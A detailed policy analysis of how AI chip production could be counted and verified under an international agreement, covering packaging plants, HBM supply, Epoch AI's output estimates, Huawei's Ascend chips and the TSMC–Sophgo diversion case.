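An inspector needs to know how many stacks go into each package to convert a count of stacks into a count of chips. A delivery of 600,000 stacks is enough for 100,000 chips that use six each, or 75,000 that use eight. Some stacks are lost because a plant may have to scrap the memory and the processor die together when packaging fails. Others wait in storage. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* assumes that the portion for Nvidia's data center GPUs was mainly HBM, bought in the second half of 2025. The number of stacks sold in a quarter therefore gives only an upper limit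 on the number of chips made from them, and months may pass before a plant uses them. Memory makers also don't see which processor die is packaged with their stacks.

The packaging plant assembles the separate parts into an AI chip. The final test, about two months after packaging begins, shows exactly how many chips work. Before that, any count of AI chips is a forecast that depends on yield.

The plant can also tell what kind of chip it has made. The notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It argue that AI chips are easy to distinguish from others by their large HBM capacity and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in training a model. The US agency's finding that foundries may not recognize an AI chip applies to an earlier stage. A foundry ships a bare die with no HBM attached, and the customer may have forbidden it to look for the matrix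 circuits. By the end of packaging, the memory is visible. The foundry rule relies on the same difference, since a foundry that does its own packaging "will know definitively" whether the final product exceeds the transistor limit.

The packaging and test plant is also the last place where a few firms handle nearly every AI chip. The US agency's original list of approved packaging and testing firms has 24 names, including TSMC, which does most of the CoWoS work. A treaty body could keep staff at the relevant plants of all 24. After testing, the chips go to server makers, cloud companies, resellers and thousands of final owners. Lin and Harithas note that exporters generally can't see whether a customer passes its chips on. If inspectors have not recorded a chip before it leaves the test line, they may have to search for it in data centers around the world.

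This advantage could shrink as more firms take up advanced packaging. It is also smaller where one company packages the chips and another does the final testing, because inspectors then have to reconcile two companies' records.

### Following a die through the plant

Totals from different firms are hard to compare because each firm counts something different and the goods take weeks to travel between them. Markings on the chips make the comparison possible. If each die carries a number that identifies its wafer and its position on that wafer, the packaging plant can record which dies went into each package, and the finished package then gets its own serial number. An inspector who finds a chip in a data center could use the serial number to trace the chip to its wafer.

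The bigger benefit is that the counts have to agree with each other. Suppose a foundry finishes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each. It reports that 42,000 of these 60,000 dies work, a yield of 70%. The packaging plant receives the 42,000 dies, uses one in each package and ships 40,000 working chips. Every die should now be in a finished chip, in storage or in the scrap.

A foundry could cheat most easily by misreporting its scrap. If the true yield was 72.2%, it could have kept about 1,300 good dies and recorded them as failures. In Shavit's example, that many chips were enough to complete a forbidden training run within a month. Yields vary from batch to batch, so an inspector who sees only the totals would have little reason to question a difference of two percentage points. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the rejected dies and watch the plant destroy them.

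Someone who steals good dies also needs memory and a place to package them. At six HBM stacks per chip, 1,300 chips need 7,800 stacks, which would have to disappear from the memory maker's records or the buyer's stock. A secret packaging line needs equipment, and the equipment makers have sales records too. A cheat who controls one firm can falsify its records fairly easily, but making the records of all four kinds of firm agree would take cooperation between companies in several countries. This would be a much weaker obstacle for a country that has all four kinds of firm on its own territory.

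A plant could defeat a registry of serial numbers by putting the same number on two chips and registering only one of them. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association, describes a "digital thread" from raw wafer to finished device, but stresses that besides good documentation, the records need digital signatures or similar methods that tie the design files and manufacturing data to the physical chip. Without that tie, an auditor can confirm that the records are consistent but not that they belong to the chips being inspected.

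### Checking the records on site

Koopmanschap and Barten compare treaty proposals, six of which would track chip production. Only two of those six also include inspections of chip plants, so the other four would need another way to check what the plants report.

Baker adapts nuclear inspection methods to the chip industry. Toolmakers would regularly report the advanced machines they make, and foundries would report their machines and their AI chips. Inspectors would compare each plant with its declared layout, which would make it harder to hide a production line behind a wall. Baker also considers checking the chipmaking machines themselves, but warns that this might be technically difficult, disrupt production and raise greater worries about trade secrets.

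Inspectors would need to check different things under different agreements. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several options, including a cap on the number of chips, a rule that plants make only authorized designs, and a complete shutdown. A shutdown is the easiest to confirm, since satellite images and electricity use would reveal a plant still running. Checking a cap requires an honest count of the chips. Checking designs requires someone to examine the chips, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors take samples, possibly midway through production.

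Scher and Thiergart rate inspections of chip plants, with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, as highly feasible within a year. That is believable for counting chips, because inspectors can watch wafers enter and packages leave without understanding the circuits. Checking a design is much harder. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), which deals with secret changes to a chip's circuits, notes that physical inspection usually destroys the sample and takes expensive equipment and many hours of skilled work, so nobody can do it for every chip.

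Checking a chip against its declared design means opening the die, which destroys it. If one die in 100 differs from the design, inspectors need to open 299 random dies for a 95% chance of including at least one altered die. If one in 1,000 differs, they need to open about 3,000. They can open fewer by sampling from each batch, because dies on the same wafer normally come from the same masks. But they can only sample batches they know about, so checking designs depends on having a reliable count.

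*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), the most direct work on these problems from that year, surveys the ways someone could tamper with a chip between design and manufacture and finds that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for chips where a successful attack would do the most harm. These would presumably include AI chips, and the small number of production lines that make them would keep the cost down.

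Ilhan and colleagues focus on verifying that chips are what they are supposed to be. A manufacturer could pass every such test and still lie about how many chips it made. But two of their proposals would also help with counting: neutral organizations to do the verification, and methods of sharing data that protect business secrets. A foundry guards its yield because competitors and customers could use the figure against it. A neutral auditor could check the yield on site and tell the treaty body only how many good dies the plant produced. Better auditing methods can only partly settle the political question of whether China would trust an auditor inside a TSMC plant, or whether the United States would trust one inside a Chinese plant.

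Even a perfect audit would cover the chips only until they leave the factory. The table lists what inspectors could learn from each kind of firm about the six questions in the first section, if they had full access to accurate records.

| Question | Toolmakers | Foundries | Memory makers | Packaging and test plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips can the industry make? | A ceiling on wafers of all kinds | Wafer capacity for each process | A ceiling set by HBM capacity | Close to a direct answer |
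| How many did it make? | No; at most, how heavily plants used the machines | Wafers and dies for each design, but not finished chips | HBM stacks sold, which set an upper limit | Yes, by type of chip |
| Who holds them? | No; only who bought the machines | No; only who ordered the dies | No; only who bought the memory | The first recipient only |
| Where do they sit together, and in what size of cluster? | No | No | No | No; at most, the first delivery address |
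| What do they compute? | No | No | No | No |
| When, and for how long? | No | No | No | No |

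## Estimating AI chip output from published data

No inspectorate has access to chip firms' internal records today, so estimates of how many AI chips the world makes rely on published company accounts, trade reports and guesses about prices. The most detailed public attempt is a model that Epoch AI released in 2026, which covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips for every quarter of 2024 and 2025. The model estimates the industry's capacity to supply advanced processor wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM. It separately estimates how many chips the four companies produced and how much of each component those chips used.

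### Wafers, packaging and memory

TSMC does not publish the number of wafers it ships from each of its manufacturing processes, but it does report the revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $10.08 billion from its 5-nanometer (5 nm) family of processes, on which it makes the dies for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and many other products. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the price is $17,500 a wafer:

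$10.08 billion / $17,500 = 576,000 wafers

The price is the weak point, because large customers may pay less than small ones. Epoch AI considers prices from $16,000 to $19,000 per wafer plausible, which gives between 531,000 and 630,000 wafers. It assumes that TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity for such wafers, give or take five percentage points, and estimates a world total of about 640,000. The total would be about 560,000 if the price and TSMC's share are both at the top of their ranges, and about 740,000 if both are at the bottom.

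TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI takes year-end figures from trade publications (35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 a year later) and draws a straight line between them. The result estimates how many wafers the packaging lines could have processed, which may exceed the number they did process.

For memory, Epoch AI estimates total sales in dollars instead of the number of stacks, by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. If a company with a 20% share earned $2 billion from HBM in a quarter, the whole market was worth $10 billion; if its share was really 22%, the market was worth $9.1 billion. The shares come from a market research firm and may be wrong, so Epoch AI checks that its quarterly estimates roughly add up to the annual totals Micron has given, $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

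### Chips from sales

The number of chips comes from a separate sales model. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the company's revenue from AI computing, splits it between chip models using comments from earnings calls, and divides each share by that chip's estimated price.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare chance to test this. He disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too low, but its total was only 2% off. Epoch AI says one possible explanation is that it credited some Blackwell revenue to Hoppers. That would barely affect the total chip count, but it would make an estimate of total computing power too low, because a Blackwell is much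 faster.

The other companies vary a great deal in how much they reveal. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, whose AI revenue also includes networking equipment and chips for other customers. Using its component model, Epoch AI estimates that 441,000 TPUs were produced in the first quarter of 2026, with a 90% range from 261,000 to 628,000. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer listed in Shanghai, stated in its annual report that it sold 117,436 units in 2025. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,000 cheap chips for small devices, a number it estimated from their share of revenue, leaving about 110,000 AI chips.

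The component figures set an upper limit on the chip counts, because the chips cannot have used more memory or packaging than existed. They are not a second, independent count, since the chip counts start from sales. Epoch AI's counts imply that the four companies took about 90% of the world's HBM in 2025. If those counts were a fifth higher, they would imply 108%, an obvious error. The limit does not reveal underestimates, which only leave more memory unaccounted for.

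### Why wafer starts are a poor indicator

Epoch AI estimates that the world's supply of advanced processor wafers for 2025 chips was 3.2 to 3.5 million. The four designers accounted for only about 12% of it, or about 400,000 wafers, but over 90% of CoWoS and HBM supply. If foundries moved one percentage point of the wafer supply, about 33,000 wafers, from phones to AI chips, the AI share would rise from 12% to 13% and the number of AI wafers would rise by about 8%, but total wafer starts would not change. At 50 good dies per wafer and two dies per chip, as in a Blackwell, those 33,000 wafers are enough for more than 800,000 chips.

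Outside estimates of the total aren't accurate enough to reveal such a shift either. Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's quarterly 3 nm wafer shipments in 2025 were 4% to 13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI suspects the gap comes from its assumption of a fixed price of $20,000 a wafer, since the real average changes with the mix of customers. An error of 4% in an estimate of the world's supply of advanced wafers would be about 130,000 wafers, a third of the number that went into AI chips, and an error of 13% would be more than that entire number.

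A shift of that size would be much easier to see in packaging and memory. To package 8% more AI chips in 2025, the four designers would have needed about seven more percentage points of the world's CoWoS capacity, when less than ten points were left. HBM was tighter still in the fourth quarter, when Epoch AI estimates that the four accounted for 97% of supply.

Epoch AI's tables list HBM that the four designers did not use as "Other", and this category can show signs of stockpiling. In the last quarter of 2024, it made up $2.65 billion of a $7.5 billion market. Chinese companies were then buying all the memory they could before US export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone sent them about 7 million stacks that month, which Epoch AI values at $1.3 to $1.7 billion. In the next quarter, "Other" dropped to $940 million.

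Probably no one would have discovered the stockpiling from this number alone at the time. The remainder had been between 32% and 36% of the market throughout 2024, so its share in the last quarter hardly stood out; only the later fall to 15% did. Epoch AI also knew from other reports what the number reflected. It warns that "Other" combines purchases by companies it does not track, idle capacity, parts in storage and errors in the model.

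The unexplained HBM in 2025 was worth about $3.5 billion, which at $15 per gigabyte would buy the memory for nearly 3 million H100s. Much of it surely went to known companies outside the four, such as Microsoft and Meta, but published data can't confirm that.

### How far to trust the error ranges

Epoch AI runs the model 10,000 times to get its ranges. Each run draws a new value for every uncertain quantity, such as a wafer price or a yield, and the published range leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results. Epoch AI writes that each quantity in its annual analysis varies independently of the others. But several could be wrong in the same direction, for instance because they all came from one analyst, and the error would then be larger than the range suggests.

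Epoch AI's estimates are mostly close to those of other analysts. It estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For AMD in 2025, the two figures are 55,000 and 52,000. The gap is larger for Google in 2025, with Epoch AI estimating 81,000 and JP Morgan 96,000, though JP Morgan's figure may include chips that Broadcom designs for other customers. Epoch AI also cites the trade site SemiWiki to confirm AMD's and Google's shares of CoWoS, but this is weaker confirmation because its figures for total CoWoS capacity come largely from the same site.

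### Months between production and sale

A chip that Nvidia sells in June contains dies that TSMC made in the winter or spring. To match chips with the wafers they came from, Epoch AI has to assume a delay. It uses 16 weeks between die and shipment in its annual analysis, but 10 weeks, with a range from 8 to 14, in the detailed methodology of its component explorer. The figures may differ partly because the delays are defined differently, since the 10 weeks run from the day the wafer is finished.

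If chips ship evenly over the second quarter of a year, the foundry made 77% of their dies in the first quarter, whether the delay from die production to chip shipment is 10 weeks or 16. It made the other 23% in the second quarter if the delay is 10 weeks, or in the last quarter of the previous year if it is 16.

The 16-week delay affects the main result because it means comparing AI chips from 2025 with wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025, roughly 3.4 million. Wafer production was growing fast, so the total for calendar year 2025 was higher, at about 3.8 million. The same 400,000 AI wafers are 12% of the lower total and a little over 10% of the higher one, which probably accounts for most of the gap between the 12% in Epoch AI's annual analysis and the "~10%" in its methodology. The conclusion about wafers is the same with either figure, but an inspector who compared a foundry's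 report for one quarter with a chip designer's report for the next could easily conclude that dies were missing when the real error was in the delay.

Some chips stay unsold for much longer, and a count based on sales misses them. When the United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI divides this by the cost of making an H20 and gets 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches other reports. According to Reuters, Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in storage at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. Epoch AI adds both groups back into its count. It can't do the same for Google and Amazon, because their manufacturing partners hold the unsold chips, which therefore don't appear on Google's or Amazon's balance sheet.

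### Huawei in 2025

For Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates instead of modeling revenue. Those estimates range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips for 2025, and they do not all count the same thing. Huawei sold mainly two models that year, the Ascend 910B, which contains one processor die, and the faster 910C, which contains two. Epoch AI counts a 910B as about 0.35 H100-equivalents and a 910C as about 0.77.

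The SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put the total at 805,000 chips, including 653,000 910Cs. The research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 each of the 910B and 910C. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cited people familiar with the company's plans and gave figures of up to 1 million dies and about 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI settled on 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. It based its 910C estimate mostly on SemiAnalysis's because that was the most detailed, so the similarity between the two is not independent confirmation of either.

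The lowest figure came from the US government. In June 2025, Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

The table gives each estimate in all three units. The conversions assume that the dies Bloomberg's sources did not assign to 910Cs went into 910Bs, and that all the chips in the Commerce Department's estimate were 910Cs.

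| Estimate for 2025 | Chips | Dies | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 1.46 million | 550,000 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.4 million | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 1.05 million | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | up to 700,000 | up to 1 million | up to 370,000 |
| Commerce Department | up to 200,000 | up to 400,000 | up to 150,000 |

Patel and colleagues' estimate is only 15% higher than Bloomberg's in chips, but almost 50% higher in dies and in H100-equivalents, because they expect far more units of the two-die model. Someone who mistook Bloomberg's million dies for a million chips would wrongly conclude that Bloomberg's estimate was higher.

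H100-equivalents can also mislead because they ignore memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, or only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running models for users.

The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 may leave out Huawei's many chips with foreign parts, as Epoch AI suggests. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) describes it as the number that Huawei could "indigenously manufacture". But *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler as saying that Ascend production capacity would be "at or below 200,000", without that restriction. Patel and colleagues reject the number outright.

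A rough check against revenue casts doubt on the high estimates. Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts Huawei's 2025 AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion. Epoch AI lists prices of $15,000 for a 910B and $20,000 for a 910C. At those prices, Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 chips implies $15 billion in revenue, twice the reported figure, which would cover only about 400,000 chips.

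Huawei did not sell every chip. Bloomberg reports that Huawei reserved about 100,000 910Cs for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. The listed prices may be too high. Cambricon's main AI chip, which has about a third of a 910C's computing speed, sold for an average of about $8,500 in 2025, so an average of $9,400 for Huawei's chips is conceivable. Huawei may also have made fewer chips than SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimate. Epoch AI calls its own ranges for Huawei "relatively unprincipled".

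### Why dies don't become chips

Huawei entered 2025 with a stockpile of processor dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that it had received more than 2.9 million from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. That is enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. Huawei could therefore package chips in 2025 from wafers TSMC had made well before, so an inspector who looked only at that year's wafer starts in China would have underestimated Huawei's chip output.

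Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's newer dies, had a capacity of about 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. They expected 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC makes phone processors with the same processes, so its wafer total, like TSMC's, does not show how many wafers went to AI chips. Huawei was also building its own plants, which SMIC's records would not cover.

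SMIC's yield is another unknown. The bank Mizuho estimated it at about 30%, according to Wccftech. Yield also depends heavily on die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI reports that the 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and that Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. If defects are equally common everywhere on the wafer, a process that yields 30% for the larger die yields about 48% for the smaller one. A wafer fits roughly 77 of the larger dies or 137 of the smaller, so it produces about 23 good larger dies or 66 good smaller ones, though each smaller die has less computing power. Without the die size, an estimate of good dies based on SMIC's wafer count could be wrong by a factor of almost three.

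By late 2025, however, SemiAnalysis thought that memory had replaced dies as the limit on Huawei's chip output. Patel and colleagues calculated that China could make enough dies for over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 but, without more foreign HBM, would have enough memory for only about 300,000. An estimate of AI chip output based on Chinese wafer capacity alone would therefore have been too high by a factor of about 17.

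China had obtained about 13 million HBM stacks before the export controls took effect, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. To estimate how much of this was left at the start of 2026, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, subtracts the memory in the chips Huawei had already made, and allows for losses in packaging. It concludes that the rest could supply 280,000 more 910Cs. The estimate falls to 150,000 if Huawei got 70% of the stacks and rises to 410,000 if it got 90%.

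The result also depends on the estimate for 2025. If Huawei made 300,000 910Cs that year, as Bloomberg's sources said, instead of the 610,000 that Epoch AI deducts, it had memory left for another 310,000 in 2026. The memory stockpile limits total production over the two years but is little help in estimating either year alone.

### Huawei in 2026

Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to use up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 chips of a new model with four, or 700,000 chips in total. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Patel and colleagues had predicted about 300,000 chips if no more foreign memory arrived.

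Epoch AI gets its total by adding up the chips made with each source of memory. It expects 430,000 910Cs with HBM from the stockpile or from smuggling in 2025, 240,000 of the new Ascend 950DT with HBM made in China, and 80,000 more 950DTs with HBM smuggled in 2026. The remaining 750,000 are 950PRs, a version without HBM. That number comes from Huawei's plans, which RTHK (2026) also reported in March. The 950PR uses slower memory that China can make in quantity. Huawei designed it for the stage of inference that processes the user's prompt, where slow memory matters less.

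The two forecasts are close for chips using Chinese HBM, at about 300,000 from SemiAnalysis and 240,000 from Epoch AI. This is partly a coincidence, because SemiAnalysis assumed 910Cs with eight stacks each, whereas a 950DT has four, so Epoch AI's forecast needs only about half as many stacks. The forecasts differ on chips using other memory because SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile of foreign HBM to be gone by the end of 2025 and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models.

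Inspectors who counted AI chips by their HBM would miss the 950PR, and with it half of Huawei's chips in 2026 and over 40% of their computing power. HBM is a good indicator for American designs, nearly all of which use it, but it becomes less reliable when a shortage gives designers a reason to avoid it.

The uncertainty about Huawei's output is small in absolute terms. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so a 4% error in Nvidia's count would be as large as Huawei's entire output. Better data on Nvidia would therefore improve an estimate of the world total more than better data on Huawei would, but an agreement that limits each country separately would require both.

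Later reports cast doubt on the Chinese HBM in Epoch AI's forecast. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. If that is right, either the 240,000 chips contain foreign memory or Huawei made fewer than that.

Rising prices confirm the shortage but make the chips harder to count. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% within two months, to more than $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000. To estimate smuggled memory, Epoch AI took unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors that allegedly supplied it and converted the money into memory at $15 per gigabyte, or $360 for a 24-gigabyte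 stack. A broker quoted in Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026) put the price of one unit of recent HBM at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At prices like that, the same revenue would represent far less memory. Epoch AI calls this part of its estimate "highly speculative".

Stan also describes how the memory gets into China. US rules ban the export of HBM on its own, but whether a finished package can be exported depends on its processor. One smuggler therefore has packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to processors too weak to be useful in data centers. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops heat them until the solder softens, remove the memory and throw the processors away. The account rests on anonymous sources and gives no quantities. If it is accurate, the packaging firms'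 records could be correct and still list the memory under processors that were later thrown away.

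## The TSMC dies that ended up in Huawei's processors

Much of Huawei's stockpile of processor dies came from TSMC, although US export controls had stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei in September 2020. TSMC knew how many wafers it had made, which design they carried and which customer they were for, but where the dies ended up became known only when someone opened a finished Huawei processor.

### From Sophgo's orders to a teardown

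US export controls apply to TSMC's plants in Taiwan because the equipment in them contains American technology. The controls bar TSMC from making chips for Huawei and require it to get a license to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China.

The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which supplies cryptocurrency mining machines. TSMC made the dies in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's best AI chip, and found a TSMC die inside. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Sophgo had ordered chips matching that die, as The Edge Malaysia reported on October 27.

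By then TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo and notified the US and Taiwanese authorities. TSMC mentions the episode in one sentence of its annual report for 2024, saying that one type of chip it made for a customer "might have been diverted" to a restricted company or its product.

Sophgo denied ever having a business relationship with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove this. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules. A third company might have bought the dies from Sophgo and passed them on to Huawei, but that would not easily explain why Sophgo would order a die that fits Huawei's processor. Reuters could not determine how the die reached the processor. US accounts differ, with the think tank CSIS describing several shell companies and a letter on the Senate Banking Committee website describing a single "intermediary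 shell entity".

Within weeks, in November 2024, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China AI-capable chips made with 7-nanometer or finer processes. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same trade blacklist as Huawei. Claims Journal (2025), carrying an April Reuters report, says TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a $1 billion fine would imply transactions worth at least $500 million.

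A year after the first teardown, TechInsights opened several samples of the newer Ascend 910C and concluded that TSMC had made their dies too. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the firm also found an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei could have built the 910Cs from dies it received before October 2024, so the finding doesn't mean that TSMC had resumed deliveries.

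### Two million dies or three million

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025, gives the lower of the two main counts. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them, to which CSIS added "if true". SemiAnalysis puts the number above 2.9 million. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that nearly 3 million chips matched Sophgo's design and "likely" went to Huawei.

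These figures do not contradict each other, since "more than 2 million" can include 2.9 million. But the difference is large in computing power. CSIS's industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. If Huawei put all the dies into 910Cs, with two in each, the results would be:

| Count | Dies | 910Cs before packaging losses | Working 910Cs | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
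| CSIS | 2 million | 1 million | 750,000 | 580,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.09 million | 840,000 |

The gap of 260,000 H100-equivalents is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025. The conversion also depends on how the finished chip is built. CSIS and Epoch AI both count two processor dies in a 910C. Tom's Hardware wrote that it has only one, which would mean the same dies make twice as many chips. It also wrote that none of the 910C's parts come from TSMC, but TechInsights' second teardown contradicts this.

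TSMC must know exactly how many dies it delivered, because it billed for the wafers. At 50 good dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies would take 58,000 wafers. An inspector with full access to TSMC's books would probably have found that the wafers, scrap and deliveries added up, and that the orders were in Sophgo's name rather than Huawei's.

### What opening a chip can prove

A teardown can identify who made a part even when the seller denies it. A lab opens the package, examines the markings and circuit patterns on each die, and compares them with parts from known manufacturers. The lab needs only a sample of the product, without cooperation from the manufacturer or any government.

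The 910B teardown alone would not have proved a violation, because TSMC had legally made Ascend dies for Huawei until 2020 and a single die could have come from old stock. The match with Sophgo's orders made that explanation much less likely. Finding the match required production records, which let TSMC check the die against its customers' designs and see which company had ordered it. The records would not have been enough alone either, but together with the teardown they linked a finished chip to a particular customer.

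Teardowns are much weaker evidence of quantity. Suppose a lab opens three 910Cs and finds TSMC dies in all three. Even if the sample were random, this result would occur one time in 20 if only 37% of all 910Cs contained TSMC dies. Samples are rarely random, because a lab opens the chips it can buy, and chips from one shipment are likely to contain dies from the same source.

TechInsights' findings apply only to the 910C samples it opened. Other 910Cs may well have had Chinese dies, since Patel and colleagues include dies from both TSMC and the Chinese foundry SMIC in their estimate of Huawei's production. The House Select Committee on China (2025) drew a broader conclusion in a December 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, writing that the evidence suggested Huawei's flagship chip "was not made in China, but in Taiwan and South Korea."

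Teardowns also come late because the lab needs a finished product, and by then the foundry may have been delivering dies for a year or more. TSMC's halt in October 2024 could prevent further deliveries but not recover the dies Huawei already had.

### What TSMC could not know and what it could have checked

TSMC had no direct way to see what happened to a die after delivery. It could not tell from its own production lines that a buyer would pass the dies to Huawei, or that Huawei would mount two of them in one processor. A routine check against the US blacklist would not have flagged Sophgo either, because Sophgo was not on it until January 2025.

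But TSMC could have refused the order without knowing about Huawei. Since October 2022, US rules had required a license to sell AI chips above a certain performance level to any company in China, so TSMC had to find out where its customer was based and how powerful the chip was. Sophgo was publicly known to be based in China. Heim argued that TSMC should not have made the die for a company headquartered there, because the design was for AI.

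The chip's performance was harder to establish, because a foundry may not be able to work it out from the design file. The Bureau of Industry and Security later found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, the threshold in its earlier guidance, could exceed the legal performance limit, so a foundry could have followed the guidance and still made an illegal chip.

TSMC did know the size of the die, however. Epoch AI puts each processor die in a 910C at about 665 square millimeters, which is very large. A foundry can ask why a customer needs millions of dies that size without reading the circuits. If they were for Sophgo's own products, 2.9 million dies would have been enough for 1.45 million two-die chips, about 12 times the number of units Cambricon sold in 2025. TSMC could have asked Sophgo who was buying the chips. A dishonest customer can invent an answer, but would find it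 difficult to support invented sales on that scale with invoices and real buyers.

TSMC may have had an even better clue in its own archive. According to Tom's Hardware, the die TSMC made in 2023 and 2024 was the processor die of the original Ascend 910, which it had produced for Huawei from 2019 to September 2020. If so, comparing Sophgo's layout with designs TSMC had already made for blacklisted customers could have exposed the order before production began. This is uncertain, because CSIS calls the parts 910B dies and the Tom's Hardware article was wrong about the 910C. But the check would be worthwhile either way, and only the foundry has the files to do it.

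Sophgo's background gave further reason for caution. Taiwanese prosecutors had raided Bitmain's operations in 2021 and accused two of its affiliates of illegally recruiting chip engineers. Four defendants pleaded guilty and paid fines. In August 2024, the Taiwanese research institute DSET reported that Bitmain was aiming to challenge Nvidia and AMD in AI chips. Neither fact suggested a link to Huawei. What Sophgo told TSMC and how TSMC vetted it are not public, so it is not known which of the available checks TSMC skipped.

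Treaty inspectors would have had a better chance at the next stage, when TSMC's dies were packaged into Huawei-branded processors. An inspector at the packaging plant could have compared the incoming dies with Sophgo's orders and seen that the finished products belonged to another company. But this would have required access to Huawei's packaging suppliers as well as to TSMC, so inspectors under an agreement that covered only the foundry would have missed it.

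### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which Alper, a Reuters reporter, describes as a reaction to the Sophgo case. The bureau wrote that the risk of designers misstating what their chips could do was "not hypothetical". Foundries must therefore now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip until a source the US government trusts shows otherwise.

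Had the rule applied to Sophgo's order, TSMC would have needed a license. TSMC made the die with a 7-nanometer-class process, finer than the rule's 16-nanometer cutoff, so the presumption would have applied. Sophgo could not have vouched for its own design, because companies based in China cannot become approved or authorized designers. It would have needed a packaging firm to certify that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. No firm could have truthfully certified that, because by the bureau's formula a die of 665 square millimeters reaches 30 billion at about 45 million transistors per square millimeter, and 7-nanometer processes are denser than that.

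The outcome is less certain if the order comes from a front company in Taiwan or in a country on the bureau's list of close partners. Designers there could become authorized if they had no Chinese parent company and agreed to let the foundry report their orders. The foundry must also complete a vetting form. It covers whether the designer is a genuine business, whether it appears on a US blacklist, whether a freight company is listed as the final destination, and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. If the form turns up a warning sign that the foundry cannot explain, the foundry must investigate before it ships.

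These are sensible questions, but a well-prepared front company with an office, a website and no history of sanctions could pass most of them. The hardest fact to establish is who ultimately controls the company, and a foundry has no special advantage in finding out. Tax authorities, banks or intelligence services may know more about the owners than the foundry does.

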